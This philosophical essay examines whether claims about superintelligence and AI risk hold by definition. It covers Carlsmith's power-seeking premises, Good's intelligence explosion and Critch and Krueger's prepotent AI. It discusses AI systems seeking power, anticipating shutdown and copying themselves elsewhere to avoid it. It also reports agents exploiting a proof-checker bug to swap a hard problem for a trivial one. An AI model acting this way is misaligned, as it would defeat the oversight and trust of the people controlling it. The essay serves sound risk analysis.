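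When people dispute what something is, Chalmers replaces the disputed word with numbered variants. In the debate about AI, one side holds that general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do (intelligence₁). Another side holds that intelligence also requires embodied experience (intelligence₂). Both sides can agree that a machine might have intelligence₁ and that no program without a body has intelligence₂. They can then ask whether a machine with only intelligence₁ could win a war or design a virus. If they agree on the answer, their dispute over whether machines can be intelligent has no bearing on the danger. If they disagree, they disagree about what machines can do, which they can investigate.

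Chalmers argues that once people agree about everything else, asking which of the two is *really* intelligence can only be a question about how they use the word or think about it. Linguists and psychologists can study that, and sometimes the answer matters. If a law banned "superintelligence", a company's lawyers would have good reason to argue about what the word covers, though the ruling would not change how the machine behaves.

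The method also applies to a single author's claim, since Chalmers recommends asking people to state their thesis without its key term. "A superintelligence would defeat any army" might become "a machine much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks would defeat any army". If the second version seems less certain to a reader, some of their confidence in the first came from the word "superintelligence".

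### Where the method stops

A dispute can be real even if people can't state it without the disputed word. Chalmers imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". If its speakers bar that word, they can't state any dispute about who is tall, even a real one.

English has a similar problem with its most basic terms. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagree about whether an act is right. They bar "right" but still disagree about whether people ought to do it. They bar "ought", and soon they have no moral words left. They may agree about every other feature of the act and have no way to say what still divides them. Chalmers says that they have reached a bedrock concept, one so basic that nobody can restate the disagreement in simpler terms, and that this does not make the dispute verbal. His other candidates for bedrock concepts include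 "conscious", as in "mice are conscious", and "exist".

When the parties can no longer state a disagreement, either they agreed all along or they have run out of relevant vocabulary. The method doesn't show which, so they have to judge that separately. Chalmers thinks people can rarely claim to have reached bedrock. If two people agree about an object's wheels, engine and purpose but disagree about whether it is a car, they disagree about the word "car". Chalmers also admits that he can't conclusively refute critics who deny that any concepts are more basic than others, and who therefore see no privileged place to stop. Those critics can still use the method, but they have to decide for themselves when to stop.

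The claim that a superintelligence would be moral may depend on a concept too basic to explain in other terms. Two people could agree that a certain machine would painlessly replace humanity with happier creatures and still disagree about whether that would be wrong, and further facts about the machine might not settle it. Forecasts of escape or conquest are different, because we can restate them in terms of passwords, factories and troops. A writer who can't restate such a forecast without the word "superintelligence" can't defend it by saying the concept is too basic to explain.

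### No true superintelligence

A prediction can also turn into a definition after it fails. The philosopher Antony Flew imagined a Scottish newspaper reader who learns of a sex attacker in an English town and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later he reads about the even worse conduct of Mr Angus McSporran in Aberdeen. Rather than admit his mistake or limit his claim to most Scots, he says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. Nobody can now prove him wrong, because he will deny that any offender is a true Scotsman. For the same reason, his claim no longer helps anyone predict how people in Aberdeen will behave.

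We can test whether a claim about AI rests on evidence by asking its author in advance what a machine would have to do to refute it. For example, someone might claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence, and engineers might then spend ten years safely containing a machine that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. If the author replies that a real superintelligence would have escaped, the claim has become true by definition. If the author replies that the machine is waiting for a better opportunity, that is still a claim about the machine, and the engineers can look for evidence of it. Optimists can also protect a claim by definition, by saying that a machine which designs a plague was never truly intelligent. So can sceptics, if they decide after each new achievement that the task didn't require intelligence.

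Sometimes an apparent counterexample does fall outside the definition. Suppose a doctor says that penicillin will cure an infection, the tablets do nothing, and a chemist finds that they are chalk. The doctor can fairly say that the patient never took penicillin, because the chemist identified the chalk without relying on the treatment's failure. Similarly, if tests that everyone had accepted beforehand show that the contained machine is poor at planning, we learn little about superintelligence from its failure to escape. It is a mistake to reclassify a machine when the only evidence is that it didn't behave as predicted.

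### A worked example: Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out a case for AI risk that barely uses the disputed words. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "intelligence" as a label for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and invites readers who dislike the term to substitute the list. In place of "superintelligence" he describes systems with three properties. (Andrew Critch and David Krueger have proposed a different replacement, "prepotent AI".)

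- *Advanced capability:* the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- *Agentic planning:* it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness:* those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and their environment.

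Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". The description is specific enough to apply to real programs. AlphaGo, for example, counts as a planner but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. The standard is lower than the one for Bostrom's superintelligence, because an APS system need not surpass people in virtually all domains.

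He then argued from six premises that such systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Two years later he published *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), which reports probabilities for the same premises from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. The running total in the table comes from multiplying Carlsmith's own probabilities.

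| Premise | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| 4. Some of them do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% | 25% |
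| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

In full, the calculation is:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5) = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The conditions matter because, without them, multiplying the premises' probabilities requires assuming that the premises are independent of one another. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) restates the premises without the conditions, which suits his purpose of criticising each premise separately.

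Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell from it which premises he had come to find more likely.

We can use Carlsmith's probabilities to calculate how much a by-definition argument would change the estimated risk. Suppose someone says that a superintelligence would by definition overcome all human resistance, and so replaces his 40% for the fifth premise with 100%. The total rises from 5% to 13%. If it is also true by definition that nobody could make the machine safe and that it would seek power, the third and fourth premises become certain too, and the total rises to 49%. The estimate is now nearly ten times as high, without any new evidence about machines.

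If the writer replies that "superintelligence" means a system with all these properties, the first premise becomes the claim that people will be able to build such a system. That is less likely than their being able to build an APS system. The doubts about the later premises now apply to the first one, and the overall probability should be about 5% again.

Reassuring definitions don't change Carlsmith's figures either. If intelligence requires a body, then no computer program is intelligent, but none of his six premises includes the claim that one is.

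The sixth premise looks most like a definition, because permanent loss of power to machines might seem to count automatically as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as, roughly, a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. He puts the chance that losing power would qualify at 95% rather than 100%, because the machines might create a good future. The superforecasters put it at only 40%, although Carlsmith regards this premise as largely a question of ethics, on which he is less inclined to defer to them. We could make the premise certain by defining "existential catastrophe" as any permanent loss of human power. The conclusion would then be only that humans will lose power, and we would need a further argument that this would be a disaster.

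The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less confident about the rest. The biggest source of the gap between their totals is whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into the loss of human control, which Carlsmith put at 40% and the superforecasters at 5%. So they disagree mainly about how well people would respond to dangerous machines, and much less about whether such machines will exist. People arguing over the word "superintelligence" could easily have missed this. Both sets of figures are several years old, and a reader who has followed the progress of AI since then may consider the first two premises certain. That would raise Carlsmith's total to about 10% if his other figures stayed the same.

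The total is less reliable than the comparison. The superforecasters' figures for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Carlsmith acknowledges that people may not fully assume the earlier premises when they judge each new one, or may hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, and either would lower the product. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* adds that the breakdown treats catastrophe as requiring a series of things to go wrong. The reviewer suspects that people would give higher estimates if they were asked instead how many things must go right for humanity to be safe. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six. When he entered low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

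A premise with its own probability can still contain a hidden step. Carlsmith supports the third and fourth premises partly by arguing that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad objects that someone can find a thing useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. A critic can therefore split these premises further and ask for evidence that the machines would lack such scruples.

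The replacement terms can also cause confusion. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, based on two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. By Chalmers's method, he should have numbered the definitions and kept the answers separate, because the average doesn't answer either question. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses a related condition, "situational awareness", meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system could know both and have little idea of how to gain power, so evidence of situational awareness isn't by itself evidence of strategic awareness.

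The choice of term can also change a forecast. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the same date. The estimates are compatible because the terms have different definitions, though Carlsmith wonders whether the definitions differ enough to explain so large a gap. Quoting the 80% as a forecast of AGI would double the superforecasters' estimate without any new evidence.

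## Does an intelligence explosion follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine?

Only part of the argument for an intelligence explosion follows from the definition. A machine that is better than people at every intellectual activity is better than people at designing machines, so it could probably design an improved one. But an explosion needs a long series of improvements, each large enough and quick enough, and a definition of the first machine can't guarantee that.

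Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Some later writers treat this argument as a matter of logic. For example, according to *I. J. Good*, an online profile from You On AI Field Guide, the recursion "follows from the definition".

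### From the definition to a better machine

Good's first step, that an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than any human, is valid. Like anything that follows from a conservative definition, it adds nothing to what people already knew about actual machines.

He then inferred that the machine could design "even better machines". An explosion requires machines better than their own designer, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains how to reach that conclusion. Suppose people designed M, the first ultraintelligent machine. M is then no more intelligent than the best machine people can design. But M is a better designer than people are, so it can design something more intelligent than that:

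M ≤ best machine people can design < best machine M can design

The conclusion that M can design a machine more intelligent than itself follows only if "people" means the same people throughout the argument. Good compared the machine with any one person, but whole companies design modern AI systems. Suppose two thousand researchers build M, and M is a better designer than any one of them but not better than all of them working together. M might then be unable to design even its own equal. The company could run two thousand copies of M, but it would have to find out how well the copies cooperate and whether it can afford them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, avoids this gap by comparing superintelligence with large groups of experts.

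The argument has another gap one generation later. M designed its successor, so being a better designer than people no longer guarantees that the successor can design a machine better than itself. For that, it must be a better designer than M. A more intelligent machine would plausibly be a better designer, but this is a claim about how intelligence relates to design ability, and it does not follow from Good's definition, which compares machines only with people.

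His final step, to an explosion, depends on several matters that the definition leaves open:

- *Existence:* whether anyone will build an ultraintelligent machine.
- *Use:* whether a machine that could design a better one would do so. Good (1962) had himself remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.
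- *Size:* how much better each successor would be.
- *Time:* how long each would take to design, build and test.
- *Cost:* how much money, energy and computing power each would need.

Good was more careful about what would follow the explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage almost always omit this condition. Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation just before it.

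### "All" and "virtually all"

Good's valid inference depends on the word "all", so it fails for Bostrom's superintelligence, which only has to excel in "virtually all" domains. A machine that surpassed people at everything except designing machines would fit Bostrom's definition but could not start Good's intelligence explosion.

Engineers find it easier to train a machine at tasks where they can check the answer quickly. If a machine surpasses people in 99 domains out of 100, the exception may well involve slow and uncertain work, such as choosing a research question. The chance that the exception is machine design may therefore be higher than the 1% we would assign if we knew nothing about which domain was missing.

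Machine design also involves many activities. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and over sixty tasks. If a machine had a 99% chance of surpassing people at each of sixty tasks, and the chances were independent, it would have a 55% chance of surpassing them at all sixty (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). The chances are probably not independent, since a machine that is good at one of these tasks is likely to be good at others. Researchers have to measure how strongly these abilities are correlated.

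Bostrom's definition also requires more than an explosion needs. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, observes that only domains concerned with increasing intelligence matter to Bostrom's argument. A machine with no understanding of poetry or diplomacy could start an explosion if it were good enough at AI research. According to Chalmers, the process could in principle begin even with a system far below human level overall, as long as it could improve itself. Fitting Bostrom's definition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for starting an explosion.

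### Improvement without an explosion

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that we can measure intelligence in points. The cleverest human scores 10 and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100. That machine designs one that scores 101, which designs one that scores 101.5, then come 101.75, 101.875 and so on, each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in the series far surpasses every human, and every one designs a better machine, just as Good said. But the gains add up like this:

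1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

No machine in the series reaches 102. If each gain is instead a tenth larger than the last (1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on), the total after n generations is 10 × (1.1ⁿ − 1), which eventually passes any number. The table gives the total gain in each case, and in another series whose gains shrink more slowly.

| Generations | Each gain half the last | Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Each gain a tenth larger |
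|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 | 15.9 |
| 50 | just under 2 | 4.50 | 1,164 |

With slowly shrinking gains, the total grows without limit, but it takes more than twelve thousand generations to rise by 10 points, which is too slow to call an explosion. All three columns fit Good's definition.

Whether successive improvements amount to an explosion depends partly on how long each one takes. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument in which Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers says the laws of physics forbid that, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that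 such a period of acceleration would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the time between generations. The time between generations can also grow. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, ten generations take 1,023 years, however large the gains.

Whether the argument works also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. A machine whose score doubles with each generation gains only one point each time on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepts that almost any measure on which his argument succeeds can be rescaled so that the argument fails. He therefore limits it to measures that fit our intuitive judgements well enough that we would recognise a high score as far beyond human intelligence. It is more practical to ask about results, such as how many weeks a machine would need to design a vaccine.

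### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers kept Good's idea but replaced the definition with premises he argued for. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one that is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
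3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because he would then have been claiming little more than that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

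To support the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. He also stipulates that "intelligence" refers only to behaviour, so philosophers who think a program could never really understand anything can accept the argument. The conclusion still matters, because behaviour that appears superintelligent would transform the world.

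To support the second premise, Chalmers introduces the idea of an *extendible method*. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. Extending such a method therefore yields a more intelligent system by definition, as Chalmers openly acknowledges. He says the real question is whether people will create AI by an extendible method. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since having better sex doesn't make the resulting children more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more faithful copy of an ordinary brain is still ordinary. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the algorithm or extend the training.

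The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can create one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. Chalmers calls the thesis a substantive claim and thinks it may be the most promising target for an opponent. If each gain were half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on), intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started.

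He then restated the argument without the word "intelligence", much as he would later advise people to do in any dispute about words. Let G be some ability that we can measure, such as programming, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G that x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold:

- We can create a system with more G than we have: G′(us) > G(us).
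- Among the systems that descend from us in this way, more G brings at least proportionately more G′. If G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

If our first creation has δ times as much G as we do, it can create something with at least δ times as much G as itself, and after n generations G is at least δⁿ times our level. So G explodes unless a defeater prevents it. For the explosion to matter, G must also be correlated with some ability H that we care about, such as scientific reasoning or waging war, so that enough G brings any given level of H. Chalmers considers it an open question which abilities meet this condition. He expects science to be a better candidate than happiness, though he notes that a good designer might be able to create happy systems without being happy.

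This version of the argument hardly relies on the concept of ultraintelligence, so a critic can't reject it on the ground that "general intelligence" is a confused idea. The critic has to say which abilities don't amplify themselves, or don't improve other abilities as they grow.

### Will the growth last?

Chalmers offered only a short defence of the proportionality thesis. He wrote that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains would stay proportionate over many generations. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers moves between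 intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries, Thorstad says, were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. His quarrel is with the rate of growth, and he thinks a claim of such rapid and sustained growth needs unusually strong evidence. He gives four further reasons for doubt:

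- *Ideas get harder to find.* In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
- *Bottlenecks.* If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole can become at most ten times faster.
- *Physical limits.* The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely makes the circuits overheat.
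- *Weak returns to computing power.* The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

The last of these depends partly on the scale used. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds therefore rise exponentially. Thorstad reasonably invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to supply a better measure, but linear growth on one scale isn't by itself evidence of slow progress.

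Genewein and colleagues respond to the point that ideas get harder to find. Economists estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many extra people takes years. A company with artificial researchers could multiply their number by about twenty within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new machines. Thorstad is right that the problems get harder for any researcher, but the pace of discovery also depends on how many researchers there are and how fast they work. An explosion requires this research effort to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems.

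The reply works less well against bottlenecks. Genewein and colleagues concede that it covers only the thinking involved in research, since even very fast researchers have to wait for experiments. But a bottleneck can still leave room for a dangerous change. A tenfold speed-up, the most that Thorstad's example allows, would fit ten years of progress into one. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but large changes over a short period credible. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to the sceptics by Tom Davidson and a co-author, argues that people should take the hypothesis more seriously than many now do.

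Bostrom's own argument makes the dispute about growth easier to see. He says that the rate at which a system's intelligence I increases equals the effort put into improving it, O, divided by its resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance, R:

dI/dt = O/R

Suppose the system does the work itself, so that O rises in proportion to I. The outcome then depends on R:

- If R also rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows in a straight line.
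- If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If R falls in proportion to 1/I, intelligence grows hyperbolically, which means that it would reach infinity in a finite time.

Bostrom explored the hyperbolic case, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He based his assumption that recalcitrance (R), the difficulty of improving the system, falls on the history of computing, assuming that capacity had doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant, since researchers had to work ever harder for each doubling. Benthall argues that R would rise because a system would find the easy improvements first.

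Benthall also tries to show that R must eventually be prohibitive. He proposes that becoming more intelligent partly means becoming better at prediction. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, by starting from better assumptions or by getting better data. Accuracy can't exceed perfection, speed can't exceed what the hardware allows, and the system has no intelligent way to choose its assumptions before it has any data. New data and hardware have to come from outside. Benthall concludes that a system could not start an explosion just by rewriting its own program.

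His link between intelligence and prediction is itself a stipulation, though a sensible one. The weakness in his argument is that the limit could be far away, so a machine could improve enormously before it came near perfect inference. AI companies also spend heavily on hardware and data, so a machine that helped to design chips or run experiments would not be confined to rewriting its own program.

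### What AI research now shows

By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of building their successors, so researchers could start to measure what Good had to guess. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible sources of friction: a shortage of training data, rising costs, the limits of neural networks, the growing difficulty of research, dependence on human concepts, the problem of evaluating superhuman work, and deliberate slowdown. They pair each with something that might overcome it and regard the strength of each as an open question.

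Evaluation is a particular problem for self-improvement, because a system that can't tell a better version from a worse one may select the wrong changes. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which an AI agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, though some protested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

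We can test the claim about machine design directly by asking a machine for a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the best result was 15% of the human method's improvement. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method. This is only one invention in one branch of the field, but Good's machine would by definition far surpass everyone at this kind of work.

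Even so, AI may already be speeding up its own development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Different analyses put the pace at between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), stresses that METR had not yet seen a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. But outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*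 (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The companies also assess their own models. Google DeepMind has set two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. A model can fall short of both thresholds and still help researchers, so this doesn't rule out a speed-up. Anthropic has its own early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

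If METR is right about Anthropic, the feedback Good described has begun before any machine fits his definition. That feedback still depends on people. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Whether the pace keeps rising may depend on how soon machines can do that work well.

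A doubling of the pace is evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that every gain is smaller than the last from the start, but it is much weaker evidence about the hundredth generation. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known model published in 1960, the population would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued.

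## Is a superintelligence uncontrollable by definition?

Even if AI systems keep improving one another until they far surpass people, people might still be able to control them. Rudnick's claim that superintelligent minds are uncontrollable by definition is true on some definitions and false on others. Some definitions describe what a system would bring about, such as changes that nobody can stop, while others, like Bostrom's, describe how well it performs. If the definition includes the loss of control, an argument that people will lose control only has to show that such a system will exist, but a definition by ability also requires premises linking that ability to the loss of control.

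### Prepotent AI

The computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote an unusually clear definition by outcome. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- *Impact:* the transformation is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
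- *Unstoppability:* no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if they all agreed to try. Changing the form it takes doesn't count as stopping it.

Asking whether people could stop a prepotent AI is like asking whether doctors could cure an incurable disease. The answer is no, but a patient learns nothing from it until someone has found out whether the disease is incurable. What matters is whether anyone will build a prepotent system. Critch and Krueger think it is probably physically possible, because there is no reason why evolution should have made humans as good as anything could be at controlling their surroundings. They describe three abilities, any of which might be enough:

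- *Technological autonomy:* outperforming the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industrialists at original research and engineering.
- *Replication speed:* copying itself and using up resources too quickly for people to intervene.
- *Social acumen:* manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources.

Each "might" here stands for a linking premise that needs evidence. To support the second, Critch and Krueger point out that a virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent than it in any ordinary sense, because the virus only has to get past the immune system. Whether a program could overwhelm civilisation in the same way depends on how fast it could take over or build computers, and on how well people protected them. Prepotence therefore depends partly on what people do. A program that spreads through the internet might be unstoppable if computer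 security were careless but only a nuisance if it were good, so engineers could not tell whether the program was prepotent by examining it alone.

Critch and Krueger use the phrase "by definition" in their argument about human extinction. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, and a prepotent AI by definition changes the Earth globally and unstoppably. As they acknowledge, it is logically possible for humans to survive such a change. They argue that an arbitrarily chosen prepotent AI would most likely make the Earth uninhabitable, just as an arbitrarily chosen planet would most likely be uninhabitable. But nobody will choose an AI arbitrarily, and they leave open how much care its developers would need to take.

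Critch and Krueger's use of "misaligned" could mislead a hasty reader. Most writers call an AI misaligned if it doesn't act according to its makers' values, but Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI misaligned only if humans could not survive it. Their definition makes it trivially true that misaligned prepotent AI means extinction. This doesn't support the claim that a prepotent AI would cause extinction if it were misaligned in the ordinary sense.

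Critch and Krueger advise against starting from the concept of superintelligence, although they grant that it simplifies some arguments about what is possible in principle. One reason is that a system could be dangerous without most of the abilities the concept requires. A program that copied itself too fast to stop would not need social skills or scientific creativity. The other reason is that Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to assume that it would behave roughly like a rational agent, and Critch and Krueger want to avoid that assumption. They recommend looking for the smallest sets of abilities that would pose a threat. Security researchers can test how quickly a program spreads without first agreeing on whether it is superintelligent. This approach also makes clear that even a proof that superintelligence is centuries away would not show that prepotent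 AI is equally distant.

### From ability to loss of control

Most writers on AI risk still define superintelligence by ability, so they have to argue that it would be uncontrollable. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) do this in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, replying to critics who say that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. One such critic, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what the machine was doing and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried. Swoboda and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2014 definition and infer that a superintelligence would be very good at planning and persuasion. They argue that it could therefore make money on financial markets and hack into military networks. They add that it "would anticipate human attempts to shut it down" and prepare countermeasures,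 such as copies of itself in many places.

As with the earlier claim about the off switch, it is fair to infer that the machine would anticipate this, but it would need means and a motive to take countermeasures. To store copies of itself elsewhere, it would need a connection to other networks, a way past their security, and computers at the other end powerful enough to run it. The machine could be far better than people at finding security flaws and still face a network that has none. Swoboda and colleagues are entitled to assume the motive, because the critics they are answering have granted for the sake of argument that the machine's goals might conflict with ours.

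In the financial example, whether the machine has a special way to get rich depends on what the definition compares it with. Bostrom compares it with humans, but the stock market as a whole already predicts short-term share prices better than almost any individual does. A machine could greatly exceed every human investor at this task and still be no better than the market, so it would have no special way to get rich.

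The critics sometimes reason the same way. Swoboda and colleagues quote an article by Blake Richards and three co-authors, who say that a superintelligence would presumably recognise that it depends on people for electricity and computer chips, and would therefore try to preserve humanity. It probably would recognise this, but the dependence would protect people only while it lasted, and Richards and his co-authors accept that a fully automated economy would end it.

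Swoboda and colleagues rely on evidence, rather than a definition, for the period before anyone has built a superintelligence. Some critics say that people can decline to build a dangerous machine. Swoboda and colleagues answer that AI systems have repeatedly surprised their developers with new abilities, and that no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for in 2023. A critic may think this evidence weak, but can't refute it by defining "superintelligence" differently.

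To get from better cognitive performance to the loss of human control, a writer needs at least four linking premises:

- *Resources:* the machine could get the computers, money, equipment and human help that its plans require.
- *Predictability:* the world is predictable enough for its plans to work.
- *Thought:* better thinking could overcome most of the obstacles that now take people years of experiment and construction.
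- *Defence:* its opponents could not match it, even with AI systems of their own.

The first premise can be defended without assuming theft. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes, in order to criticize it, an argument that AI systems could gradually come to control the future because they would gain power and resources more easily than people do. In this argument, owners and customers hand over much of what the machines need.

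Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes the second premise. It argues that economies, societies and ecosystems are often computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can work out what they will do any faster than they do it. A superintelligence trying to direct civilisation would then face the same uncertainty as human planners. This is a good objection to any plan that requires exact forecasts, but the machine would only need to predict better than its opponents. A general, for example, can win a war without knowing next year's weather by preparing for several kinds of weather and adjusting faster than the enemy.

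An extreme example shows the limits of thought. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. A reader's comment at Understanding AI criticises this claim. Even if Yudkowsky was right, the machine would need other observations to find out whether Newton's theory or Einstein's was true, because the two predict almost exactly the same fall and the difference is far too small for a webcam to detect.

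Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It could measure things only with finite precision, would need time and energy to build things, and would have to wait for experiments on anything it couldn't simulate well, such as living organisms. They add that these limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Likewise, the limits don't settle whether a machine could overpower humanity.

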